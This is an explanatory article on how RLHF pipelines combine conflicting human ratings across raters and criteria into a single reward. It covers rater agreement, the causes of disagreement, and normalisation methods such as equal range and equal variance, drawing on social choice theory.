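# Combining conflicting human preferences on several criteria into one reward signal

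## How do many human judgements become one training score, and how much do people disagree?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models, the systems behind chatbots, on people's judgements of their responses. People judge sample responses, developers fit a scoring function to the judgements, and further training shifts the model towards responses that score highly. The method exists because most people can recognise a good answer, even though nobody can write down in advance what would make one good for every question.

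The people judging responses disagree, and a response can be good in one way but not another, such as helpful but unsafe, or accurate but badly written. Training needs one number per response, so a person or a formula has to determine how much each judgement counts. This is a problem in social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to turn many people's preferences into one collective decision. The field developed around elections, long before language models existed.

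### The training pipeline

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three further steps OpenAI used to turn such a model, GPT-3, into one that follows instructions. First, about 40 contractors wrote examples of good responses, which the model learned to imitate. Second, the contractors acted as raters, ranking between four and nine responses from best to worst for each of some 33,000 prompts. OpenAI used these rankings to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score. Third, the language model wrote responses to new prompts, the reward model scored them with no human judging them, and a learning algorithm made high-scoring responses more likely. In this role the language model is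 called the policy, meaning a probability distribution over possible responses.

Left to itself, the last step would drive the policy towards whatever odd text happens to score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used this total reward:

total reward = score − β × log(probability under the policy ÷ probability under the starting model)

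If the policy has doubled the probability of a response, the logarithm is 0.69, and with β = 0.1 the response receives a penalty of 0.07 points. The penalty discourages the policy from settling on one kind of output and keeps its responses close to those used to train the reward model.

A smaller β also makes a small difference in score matter more. When two responses are equally likely under the starting model and their scores differ by one point, training that reaches the optimum of this objective makes the higher-scoring response 2.7 times as likely as the other at β = 1, and 148 times as likely at β = 0.2. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, warn that, for this reason, errors in combining people's judgements can look minor in the reward model but become large in the policy.

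### Rater, criterion, response

The reward model is built from a table of ratings organised by rater, criterion and response. Suppose a user asks whether they can take ibuprofen with blood-pressure tablets, and Anna, Ben and Carla rate two responses on a scale from 1 to 7. Response P explains the interaction and gives doses, while Response Q is short and refers the user to a pharmacist.

| Rater | Criterion | Response P | Response Q |
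|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Helpfulness | 6 | 4 |
| Anna | Safety | 5 | 6 |
| Ben | Helpfulness | 6 | 3 |
| Ben | Safety | 5 | 5 |
| Carla | Helpfulness | 5 | 4 |
| Carla | Safety | 1 | 7 |

Training needs one score for P and one for Q, so these twelve ratings must be combined across raters and criteria. Averaging the six ratings for each response gives P 4.67 and Q 4.83, so Q wins. But if each rater adds up their own two ratings for each response and votes for the one with the higher total, Anna and Ben vote for P, Carla votes for Q, and P wins two to one.

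Real tables are far larger, and nearly all their cells are empty. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) compared the public preference datasets and found that two of the best known have only one rater per prompt. Nobody can tell from such data whether a second person would have disagreed.

Developers can ask for judgements in different forms, and the form determines who reduces them to a single score. A rating assigns a number to one response, as in the table above. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early paper in the same line of research, first asked for ratings from 1 to 10. A rating can carry more information than a choice, but the ratings made it hard to tell how well a rater was working, and the final version had raters pick the best of several responses. Ratings also differ because people use scales differently,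 with one person rarely going above 5 and another rarely going below it.

When raters make an overall comparison, they weigh the criteria themselves and report only which response is better. The developer can still influence how they weigh them through the instructions. Ouyang and colleagues told raters to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. For evaluation, they also collected an overall rating from 1 to 7 and eleven yes-or-no labels for each response, on such points as whether it made up facts or gave harmful advice.

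The third option is a comparison on a single criterion. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic had raters choose the more helpful response in one set of conversations and the more harmful response in another. Reward models trained mainly on one set did much worse than chance on the other. Unrelated criteria would have left them near chance, so the two criteria often conflicted. A model trained on a mixture of both sets learned to handle both. The raters decided for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, so disagreements between them may partly reflect different definitions.

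### From comparisons to scores

A comparison yields a winner, and a reward model has to yield a number. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

This is the logistic function. Equal scores give 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) applied the model to people's choices between short video clips of an agent's behaviour. It compared the scores to Elo ratings in chess. The gap between two clips' scores predicts how often people choose one over the other, just as the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Because only the differences matter, adding 10 to every score changes nothing, so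 developers fix the zero point by convention.

Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. For each comparison the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

loss = −log P(the response the rater chose is preferred to the one the rater rejected)

If A scores one point above B and the rater chose A, the loss is 0.31. If the rater chose B, it is 1.31, and training pushes the two scores closer together.

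Suppose ten raters compare A and B, and seven choose A. The loss is smallest when the predicted probability of choosing A is 70%, which corresponds to a score difference of 0.85. The fitted difference is the same whether all ten raters lean mildly towards A, each choosing it seven times in ten, or seven firmly prefer A and three firmly prefer B.

Most training pipelines use a pooled reward model, fitted to everybody's judgements together without a record of who made which. The usual justification, as Halpern and colleagues describe it, is that raters are interchangeable and their conflicting preferences are noisy observations of a common truth. If the raters really do disagree, the fitted model behaves like a classical voting rule instead. The 2017 work on video clips also assumed a fixed probability that a rater errs, however large the gap in quality.

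Some recent work still treats disagreement as noise. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that the share of noisy labels in common preference datasets ranges from very small to nearly 50%. If disagreement is noise, almost half the labels in the worst dataset are mistakes, but two equal groups with opposite tastes would produce the same figure. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore distinguishes label noise from preference ambiguity, where several answers are valid for users who want different things.

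### How often raters agree

The early training papers reported agreement rates mainly as a check on quality. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, the researchers and their paid raters chose the same response out of four 44% of the time when the task was to continue a text with a given sentiment, and 38% of the time when it was to summarise Reddit posts. Guessing would give 25%. The researchers agreed with one another only about 60% of the time, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023).

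Stiennon and colleagues responded by giving raters detailed instructions, a shared chat room and regular feedback. Their raters agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons between two summaries, while the researchers agreed with one another on 73%. Part of the earlier mismatch, then, came from raters not knowing what the researchers wanted, and training fixed that, but the researchers still disagreed among themselves.

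Ouyang and colleagues studied a much broader range of tasks. The raters who produced their training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a separate group who had not gone through the screening test agreed 77.3% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues also trained reward models on data from four fifths of their raters and tested them on the rest. Accuracy fell from 72.4% for the raters used in training to 69.6% for the others. This small drop is fairly good evidence that the raters shared a standard, at least among contractors from the same few vendors.

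We cannot tell from an agreement rate, however precisely measured, whether raters disagree because they make mistakes or because they have different preferences. Two raters would agree 72.6% of the time if one response in every pair were really better and each rater independently missed it with probability 16.4%. Two raters drawn at random would also agree 72.6% of the time if nobody made mistakes and, on every pair, 83.6% of people truly preferred one response and 16.4% the other.

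Later studies found no higher agreement. *HREF* (2024), a test of how well models follow instructions, collected four judgements per item and found average agreement of 67.0%, ranging from 59.5% to 74.3% across eleven kinds of task. Agreement drops further where the criterion is unfamiliar. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 people judged 900 responses for how well they supported the user's own agency, and the agreement between one person and the average of the others was 0.320 on a scale where 1 is perfect. An AI judge came closer to the human average, at 0.583. The researchers suspected that the raters had too little time or knowledge for the task. This again attributes disagreement to noise, which is plausible here.

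### What raters disagree about

Separating noise from real disagreement requires examining the disputed cases. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) does this with two datasets in which several people judged each pair of responses. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four raters each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. Excluding pairs on which everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference, raters disagreed about the better response on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. On 11% and 15% of all pairs respectively, each response had at least one rater who found it significantly better. The usual public version of HelpSteer2 omits the pairs with high disagreement, so it understates how much the raters disagreed.

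Three of the researchers then read a sample of 50 disputed pairs from each dataset and assigned each pair one or more causes of disagreement.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format (lists, headings, paragraphs) | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
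| Refusal on grounds of safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal on grounds of ability | 4% | 4% |
| Complying versus refusing | 5% | 4% |
| One form of refusal versus another | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Only the last row fits the noise view easily, since one rater may miss a mistake that another catches. Most of the other disagreements come from taste or from two people understanding the prompt differently. The samples are small, and the researchers inferred the causes from the texts without asking the raters. Even so, length and format top the table, and a great many disagreements would have to be misclassified for rater mistakes to be the main cause.

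Zhang, Wang and colleagues also tested how reward models score such pairs. When no rater had rejected the majority's choice, a Bradley–Terry model trained on the majority's choices gave the response it scored higher an average 79% chance of being preferred. When most raters had called the pair a tie, the average was still 66%. The gaps in score were similar on pairs where raters were split and pairs where they agreed.

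### Whether disagreement follows a pattern

People can differ about how much a criterion matters before they judge any responses, so their disagreement may not all be random error. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and rated the responses on a slider recorded as a number up to 100. Before the conversations, participants rated how important different qualities were to them. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89 out of 100, with little spread. Reflecting the user's own values averaged 54, with answers spread widely on both sides.

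The ranking of the models also depended on who rated them. Compared with the overall ranking, one model fell seven places among participants from Asia, and another rose seven among those from Africa. Some of this is chance, since rankings from samples of 100 people were unstable anyway, and participants chose their own topics. A second result is harder to attribute to chance. Kirk and colleagues simulated letting 100 Americans choose a model for everybody. The model chosen by 100 white people tended to suit the whole population better than the one chosen by a representative 100, but it suited non-white participants worse. They also stress that no model was the favourite of American participants more than 45% of the time. This is less striking than it sounds, because participants saw up to four responses at once, and random choice among four would give 25%.

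Raters can express only as much disagreement as the responses they see allow. If a grieving user writes to a chatbot, some people would want an answer that speaks to their faith and others a secular one, but raters who see four secular answers can only disagree about the wording. Zhang, Milli and colleagues therefore deliberately wrote responses that differed in values, and the polling firm YouGov showed them to 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. In every country, preferences varied widely along two dimensions, from traditional to secular values and from an emphasis on security to one on self-expression. Some of that spread would appear even if people chose at random, because each person's position is an average over a limited number of choices. The evidence that models vary less than people is firmer. The English answers of 21 models clustered at the secular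 and self-expressive end, in a region that held 41% of the human scores, and in 60% to 80% of cases four samples from a model included no traditional answer, or none that stressed security. Datasets built from such samples will understate disagreement about values and mostly record disagreement about style, which may be one reason length and format come first in the table above.

The same researchers later collected Community Alignment, a dataset in which 3,603 people made 233,319 comparisons between responses from a model instructed to represent diverse values. For each of 2,582 prompts, at least ten people compared the responses, enough to tell a narrow majority from a wide one.

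*Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) let raters accept several responses instead of forcing them to choose one. Twenty Malaysians took part, and three of them judged each of 107 prompts, marking each of three responses as acceptable or not. The paper's motivating example is the date of the country's independence, which can be given as 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed. On 79% of the prompts, a majority accepted at least two responses, so picking a single winner would discard an answer that most raters found acceptable. This percentage is weak evidence of coherent differences in outlook, because participants accepted 65% of all responses, and accepting at random at that rate would produce the same pattern on about 80% of prompts. The case for real differences rests on the reasons participants wrote down.

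In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found 683 pairs of near-identical items in PRISM rated by the same person. In 20% of these pairs, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points. One participant rated the same chatbot greeting 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. A clash of values doesn't explain this inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that people often answer without having a preference, or make one up on the spot from whatever catches their attention.

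This seems to support the noise view, except that the errors did not cancel out. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100, the less consistent half of the raters gave ratings about 13 points lower than the more consistent half. Removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of the link between inconsistency and lower ratings may be an artefact, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. If the link holds up, collecting more judgements from the same kind of raters would not remove the bias.

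Raters can also disagree because they interpret a criterion differently, which consistency checks do not detect. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean comforting, and each may apply their own meaning consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues would discard or downweight answers with no preference behind them, rewrite questions that people understand in different ways, and keep disagreement that reflects what people value. They leave open whether such filtering produces a better reward model. The filtering also requires repeating questions and recording who answered them, but a pooled reward model is fitted without that record.

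## Why can one rater's view on one criterion outweigh everyone else's?

Adding up the ratings can let one person decide the result, even if developers have removed every careless answer and each remaining rating shows what its rater thought. A sum counts every point equally, whoever awards it and on whichever criterion, so raters who spread their scores widely affect the result more than raters who stay near the middle of the scale.

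Say a user asks how to repair a microwave oven that no longer heats. Response A gives full instructions for opening it, while Response B explains the likely faults and recommends a technician. Three raters score both responses from 1 to 10.

| Rater | Criterion | Response A | Response B | Gap (A − B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Helpfulness | 10 | 2 | +8 |
| Ana | Safety | 6 | 7 | −1 |
| Ben | Helpfulness | 6 | 5 | +1 |
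| Ben | Safety | 4 | 6 | −2 |
| Chloe | Helpfulness | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Chloe | Safety | 5 | 7 | −2 |
| Total | | 37 | 33 | +4 |

A wins by 37 to 33, although Ben and Chloe each give B the higher total and all three raters consider B safer. Together they favour B on safety by five points, but Ana alone favours A on helpfulness by eight. B would win by 31 to 27 if her two helpfulness ratings were left out. If they are counted, Ana would have to narrow her gap from eight points to three for B to win.

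### How spread becomes influence

The weights in a sum do not show how much each part contributes to the result. A part that hardly varies from one response to the next can't change which response comes first, however large its weight. To measure the contribution, take a weighted total T and one of its components, with score s and weight w:

share of s = w × Cov(s, T) ÷ Var(T)

The variance Var(T) measures how widely the totals spread across responses. The covariance Cov(s, T) measures how much the component and the total rise and fall together. The shares of all components add up to 100%.

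Suppose two independent criteria have equal weights, and their scores have standard deviations of 3 and 1. Their variances are the squares of these, 9 and 1, so the total has a variance of 10, of which the first criterion contributes 90% and the second 10%. A developer who chose equal weights probably wanted each criterion to contribute half, which would require tripling the second criterion's weight.

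Conflict between the criteria makes this worse. If their correlation is −0.5 instead of zero, the shares become 107% and −7%. The second criterion still has a positive weight, but responses with higher totals now tend to do slightly worse on it. If the first criterion is helpfulness and the second is safety, training on the total would favour less safe responses. Bai and colleagues found that helpfulness and harmlessness often conflict in practice.

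With only two responses, a component's share is its gap divided by the total gap. Ana's helpfulness ratings have a share of 8 ÷ 4, or 200%. Ben's helpfulness ratings have a share of 25%, and the safety ratings of all three raters together have a share of −125%. The same arithmetic applies when developers add separately trained reward components during training.

### Strong feeling or a habit with the scale

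Ana may have scored A eight points higher than B because A is exactly what she needs and B would be useless to her. In that case it may be reasonable to let her preference decide, since Ben and Chloe prefer B only slightly. Or she may give a 10 to anything good and a 2 to anything disappointing, while Ben and Chloe mostly give scores near the middle of the scale. Her eight-point gap might then reflect no stronger a preference than Ben's one-point gap.

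*Baby Bear*, a comparison of rating scales by Han, Yu and colleagues (2024), describes the same problem in product reviews. One reviewer gives five stars to anything that is "not bad", while another reserves them for products that exceed expectations. The paper also points out that, on a labelled scale, the distance from "slightly negative" to "moderately negative" may differ from the distance from "moderately negative" to "strongly negative". So even to Ana, her eight-point gap on helpfulness may not mean eight times as much as her one-point gap on safety.

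The claim that Ana gains more from A than Ben and Chloe lose is an interpersonal comparison, because it compares the size of one person's gain or loss with another's. Economists have long argued about such comparisons. They describe a person's preferences with numbers called utilities, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to obtain from choices between gambles. For example, Ana might be indifferent between a middling response for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of her favourite response and a 30% chance of her least favourite. The middling response then lies 70% of the way up her utility scale. This method makes the gaps between her own utilities comparable with one another.

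Ana's utilities are not comparable with Ben's, because doubling all of hers would describe the same choices. Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord write in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* that two people's utilities alone don't give meaning to the claim that Alice's preference for coffee over tea is twice as strong as Bob's for beer over vodka.

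If the ratings in the table are utilities in this sense, multiplying all of Ana's by 0.4 changes neither her order of preference nor her choices between gambles. But it shrinks her overall gap in favour of A from 7 points to 2.8. Ben and Chloe together favour B by 3 points, so B now wins. The result therefore depends on a multiplier that Ana's preferences do not determine.

More ratings from Ana would help only in part, by showing how unusual this gap is for her. If her past ratings have a standard deviation of 3 and those of Ben and Chloe have a standard deviation of 1, gaps like this are fairly common for her. Dividing each rater's gap by their standard deviation gives 2.3 points for A and 3 for B, so B wins. If Ana's standard deviation is also 1, the gap is exceptional and A wins. But we can't tell from a wide spread whether a person feels strongly about most responses or just uses more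 of the scale.

Some differences that look like habits may also be something the developers want to learn. For the mental health dataset in *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (Lamparth, Grabb and colleagues, 2025), eight clinicians rated answer options from 0 to 100 by how valid they considered each one. The questions concerned triage and record-keeping, where several answers can be defensible. Some clinicians accepted many answers and others few. Lamparth and colleagues assumed that most of this variation was legitimate, because experts can hold stricter or more lenient criteria. If they are right, correcting the ratings so that every clinician had the same average would discard professional judgement.

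### Correcting each rater's scale

Normalisation means rescaling ratings to a common mean, range or spread before adding them. The mildest version subtracts each rater's average from that rater's scores. This doesn't change the outcome in the microwave example, because each rater scored both responses, and subtracting the same number from both scores leaves the gap between them unchanged.

Correcting for each rater's average matters when raters see different responses, as they do in most real datasets. Suppose strict Dan, who averages 4, gives Response X a 5, and generous Eve, who averages 7, gives Response Y a 6. Y has the higher raw score, but X is one point above Dan's average and Y is one point below Eve's, so X ranks higher after the correction. But the correction would be a mistake if Dan's average were low only because he happened to receive poor responses.

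Two stronger corrections also change the spread of each rater's scores. Equal range rescales them so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Equal variance divides them by their standard deviation. Both would limit Ana's influence, but with only two responses they also make every nonzero gap the same size. If the developers rescale each row of the microwave table separately, A receives two votes, B receives three, and all information about strength of preference is lost.

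To keep some of that information, the developers have to estimate how each rater uses the scale from the scores they gave other responses. Most raters score only a few responses, so the estimates are rough, and a single careless 1 or 10 can determine a rater's whole estimated range. Statisticians usually handle this with shrinkage, which moves each rater's estimate towards the average of all raters, and moves it further when it is based on fewer ratings.

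### A test of individual calibration

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, a single-author workshop paper, tested this approach on the slider ratings in PRISM. Raj first trained one pooled reward model on PRISM and then predicted each person's ratings from its scores:

predicted rating = slope × reward score + offset

The offset captures how generous a rater is. The slope captures how many rating points the rater adds when the reward score rises by one. Shrinkage then gives the rater's own estimate this weight, and the average of all raters the rest:

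weight = variance between raters ÷ (variance between raters + uncertainty of this rater's estimate)

On PRISM, Raj estimated a variance of 115.7 between raters' offsets, and individual ratings differed from the predictions with a standard deviation of 23.5 points. At these values, a rater's own offset gets a weight of about 0.56 after six ratings and 0.91 after fifty. Someone who appears 20 points more generous than average would get a correction of about 11 points after six ratings and 18 after fifty.

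Raj fitted these corrections for 1,394 raters and tested them on ratings not used in the fitting. The table gives the error in slider points, with large misses counting more than small ones.

| Calibration | Error |
|---|---|
| None | 27.13 |
| One slope and offset for everyone | 25.52 |
| Individual, without shrinkage | 23.73 |
| Individual, with shrinkage | 23.33 |

Calibrating each rater individually, with shrinkage, reduced the error by 8.58% compared with a common calibration. The gain fell to 5.88% in a stricter test that left out whole conversations. Raters use the scale consistently enough for individual calibration to improve predictions, but even the best method was off by about 23 points on a 100-point scale.

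The share of pairs in which the model correctly predicted the preferred response stayed at 68.34%, because multiplying one person's scores by a positive slope and adding an offset never changes which of two responses scores higher for that person. Any benefit from this rescaling has to come from steps that use the size of the scores.

Most of the improvement came from correcting the offsets, which alone reduced the error by 7.46%. Correcting only the slopes reduced it by 0.74%. The study therefore provides more evidence about strict and generous raters than about differences in spread, which gave Ana her influence. The slope is also an imperfect measure of scale use. A rater who uses the whole slider but whose preferences differ from the pooled model's predictions would have a small slope, and Raj attributes most of the variation in slopes on PRISM to differences in values between raters.

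The method made predictions worse for 28.1% of raters. It did worse than a shared calibration when each person gave about three ratings, and better only with five or more. Raj warns that shrinkage pulls estimates for people with few ratings towards the average, which could hide real differences if those people come mostly from underrepresented groups.

Beyond PRISM, the results were mixed. The error fell by 9.66% on the harm ratings in PluriHarms. HelpSteer2 does not identify its raters, so Raj treated its five criteria as five raters. When Raj trained the reward model on coherence ratings alone, the correction reduced the error by 42% with Phi-3-medium as the base model, but increased it by 171% with Llama-3-8B and 110% with Yi-1.5-34B. On PRISM and PluriHarms, where the raters were people, the method helped with all three base models that Raj tried. The failures still show that the correction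 can greatly increase the error when the underlying reward scores are poor, since the two failing models gave nearly all responses similar coherence scores.

Even if we could predict everyone's ratings perfectly, we would still have to decide how to add them up. For example, we might know that Ana will give A a 10 and B a 2, but not how much that eight-point difference should count against Ben's and Chloe's.

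### Six ways to equalise two raters

Two raters, P and Q, score four responses from 0 to 100.

| Rater | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 100 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Q | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Both raters use the full scale, so their points count equally under equal range, and B beats A by 105 points to 100. Under equal variance, A wins. The standard deviation is 42.6 for P's scores and 50 for Q's, so dividing by it makes P's points count for more.

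Cotton-Barratt and colleagues discuss six such methods. Each divides a rater's scores by some measure of their spread. The table shows the results of applying all six to P and Q.

| What the method makes equal | P's scores divided by | Q's scores divided by | Total for A | Total for B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 100 | 100 | 1.00 | 1.05 | B |
| Distance from mean to highest score | 73.8 | 50 | 1.36 | 2.07 | B |
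| Distance from lowest score to mean | 26.3 | 50 | 3.81 | 2.19 | A |
| Standard deviation (or variance) | 42.6 | 50 | 2.35 | 2.12 | A |
| Average distance from the median | 26.3 | 50 | 3.81 | 2.19 | A |
| Average difference between two responses | 50.8 | 66.7 | 1.97 | 1.60 | A |

All six apply the same formula to P and Q, so any of them could be described as fair. The economist Amartya Sen made this objection to equal range in 1970. He proposed an equally symmetrical alternative that gives each person's worst option 0 and makes their utilities add up to 1. For a fixed number of options, this is equivalent to the third row. The philosopher Andrew Sepielli later suggested the second row for much the same reason.

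Economists have derived several normalisation methods from principles that seem unrelated. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) shows that many of the best-known methods are weighted sums of utilities that differ only in the implicit unit for each person's utility. An argument for a particular normalisation is therefore an argument for measuring each person's utility in a particular unit.

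### The case for equal range

Relative utilitarianism rescales each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1 and then adds them. In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) derived this method from weakened versions of Kenneth Arrow's conditions for collective decisions. One of Arrow's conditions, independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires the collective ranking of two options to depend only on how people rank those two. Dhillon and Mertens argue that nobody who wants to compare strengths of preference can accept this, because the evidence that one person prefers A to B more strongly than another does must come from how both of them place A and B relative to other options. They therefore removed the part of the condition that makes the collective ranking ignore strength of preference, and showed that relative utilitarianism is the only method that satisfies the weakened conditions.

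If we give up independence, adding a response that nobody would choose can change the winner. Suppose P and Q also score a fifth response, E. P gives it 0, and Q would put it at −100, as far below A as A is below B. Q's range doubles, so Q's preference for B over A counts half as much as before, and A now beats B by 1.50 to 1.05.

Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, give a simpler derivation. They begin with a theorem by John Harsanyi. Suppose that individuals and society all choose consistently between gambles, and that society never goes against a unanimous preference. Then society must be maximising a weighted sum of individual utilities. The theorem leaves the weights open, and Börgers and Choo add three conditions to fix them:

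- Separability: the relative weight of two people depends only on their own preferences. This rules out giving someone extra weight for disagreeing with the majority.
- Invariance: the weights stay the same when people change their minds only about redundant options, meaning options that everyone regards as equivalent to some gamble over the others. Together with separability, this rules out giving someone less weight for having bad taste.
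- Anonymity: everyone receives the same treatment. With the other two conditions in place, all weights on the 0-to-1 scale must then be equal.

Equal variance violates the invariance condition. If we return to P and Q's original four scores and add a response E that both raters consider exactly as good as C, A still wins under equal variance. But if both consider E exactly as good as A, as they would if E were a copy of A, the standard deviations become 48.2 and 49.0, and A loses to B by 2.07 to 2.14. Under equal range, B wins in both cases. This weakness of equal variance could matter for language models, because responses sampled from one model are often near-copies of each other.

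These results are limited in two ways. Börgers and Choo describe what can be inferred from a planner's choices if those choices meet the three conditions, and they say they are not asking how anyone should compare people. Their proof also requires at least three people and more than six times as many options as people, which is far more options than the handful of responses raters usually see for one prompt.

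The argument starts without a comparison between people but ends with one. In an earlier derivation, Dhillon (1995), in *Extended Paretian Rules and Relative Utilitarianism*, names anonymity as the most likely source, because it rules out using different scales for different people. Börgers and Choo later found errors in the published version of that theorem, but the observation helps explain their own. Anonymity requires treating everyone alike, and once the other conditions have made the 0-to-1 scale the relevant one, this implies that the step from worst to best counts equally for everybody. Other economists have reached the same rule in different ways. According to *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024), Edi Karni based comparisons of utility between people on an impartiality axiom.

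### The case for equal variance

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer equal variance. They write mainly about a person who is unsure which moral theory is true and wants to give each one fair influence, but they expect their arguments to also apply to comparisons between people. Their standard is "equal say", meaning that theories the person is equally confident in should have equal influence on decisions.

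They reject equal range because it looks only at the two extreme scores. In one example, Sophie is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism whose best and worst outcomes are ten billion happy lives and ten billion lives of agony. She is 1% confident in a theory that forbids all lying. A murderer comes to her door, and she could save her family by lying. Equal range makes a lie as bad under the second theory as ten billion lives of agony are under the first, so the theory in which she has only 1% confidence determines that she shouldn't lie.

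One rater can also outweigh another when their scores span the same range. Suppose one rater gives half of 100 responses a 1 and the other half a 10. Another gives one response a 1, one a 10, and divides the rest between 5 and 6. Both have a range of nine points. But if the first rater scores two responses 10 and 1, and the second scores them 5 and 6, the first rater's preference counts nine times as much. Rescaling each rater's scores to have equal variance reduces that ratio to about 1.6.

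But equal variance also magnifies the second rater's rare extremes. The gap between that rater's 1 and 10 counts more than five times as much as any gap the first rater can produce. If Ana is normally as moderate as the second rater, equal variance would give her even more influence over the microwave question. Anyone who considers rare extreme ratings a sign of strong feeling will welcome that, but if those ratings are mostly slips or misunderstandings, equal range does less damage.

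Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also offer two formal arguments. The first represents a rater's scores as a point in space, with one axis for each option. A rater who gives every option the same score has no influence, so influence can be measured as the distance to the nearest point where all scores are equal. With ordinary straight-line distance, this is proportional to the standard deviation, so equal say requires equal variance. If distance is instead the sum of the differences along all axes, equal say requires an equal average distance from the median. If it is the largest single difference, equal say requires equal range. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues consider straight-line distance the most natural choice because it treats all directions alike, but they accept that this argument alone cannot decide the question.

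Their second argument is based on voting power, the chance that one more vote changes the result. They ask how much a theory would gain, by its own standards, if the decision-maker became slightly more confident in it. Equal variance is the only method that makes this gain the same for every theory. If one counts only how often the theory would change the decision, not how much it gains each time, the argument favours the method in the last row of the table instead. Since equal variance does well in both arguments under the assumptions they find most natural, they "tentatively" conclude that it is the best of these methods. A collaborator on the project was less satisfied, writing in the blog post *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that the work had in a certain sense failed because no normalisation clearly stood out.

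### Which responses to normalise over

Both methods measure a rater's range or variance over a set of responses. Developers could use only the responses to a single prompt, but this assumes that every prompt matters equally to every rater. Someone who cares a lot about medical advice and very little about limericks would have the same influence on both. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also prove that any method of this kind can rank A above B, B above C, and C above A when comparing each pair separately.

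They prefer to normalise over all the decisions a person might face, which lets some decisions matter more than others. But a dataset contains only the responses each rater saw. PRISM participants chose their own topics, so a person who asked about abortion probably saw more objectionable answers than one who asked for recipes. The first person's ratings would spread more widely for that reason alone, and scaling everyone's ratings to equal variance would then give each of that person's ratings less weight.

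Developers could avoid this problem by having everyone rate the same two reference responses. *Fair Utilitarianism* describes a general version of this idea, in which, for each person, a "good" option has a utility of one and a "bad" option has a utility of zero. The choice of topics would no longer affect anyone's scale, but developers would still be assuming that the difference between the bad response and the good one matters equally to everyone.

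The right choice also depends on the purpose of the normalisation, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish three. Developers who want to estimate how strongly people feel should correct Ana's eight points only as far as they have evidence that she uses the scale differently, and let her prevail if her preference really is that strong. Developers who want to limit any one person's influence for fairness can shrink her gap even if it accurately reflects her preference. Others may believe that there is no fact about whose preference is stronger, and use a common scale only as a basis for agreement. In that case, no further data about Ana could show that the scale was wrong.

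## What does pairwise comparison repair, and what does it leave?

Developers can avoid choosing a common scale by asking raters only which of two responses is better. Suppose a rater has a private score for every response and converts it into a rating by a personal rule f. If f is strictly increasing, so that a higher private score always produces a higher rating, then

f(score of A) > f(score of B) exactly when score of A > score of B

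The rater therefore picks the same response whatever f is. Unlike normalisation, pairwise comparison doesn't require estimating how each rater uses the scale. It also removes uneven distortions that shifting or stretching the scale can't correct. For example, a rater might squeeze all good responses between 9 and 10 but spread bad ones from 1 to 8.

In the microwave example, Ana picks A while Ben and Chloe pick B, so B wins by two votes to one. Ana's overall gap of seven points counts as one vote, as would a gap of 0.7 or 70 points. The comparison also discards any information in that gap about how strongly she prefers A.

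Developers may accept that loss because correcting ratings can do harm. The programme chair of a 2012 machine learning conference tried normalising reviewers' scores and found it "significantly harmful" (quoted in Wang and Shah, 2018, *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*).

Pairwise comparison completely removes differences in how raters use the scale only if they have to choose. Many interfaces also offer a tie, or grades such as "slightly better" and "much better", so each rater has to decide how large a difference must be before they report it. Ben prefers B by one point overall. If he calls anything under two points a tie, the vote on the microwave question is one to one.

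### How much more reliable comparisons are

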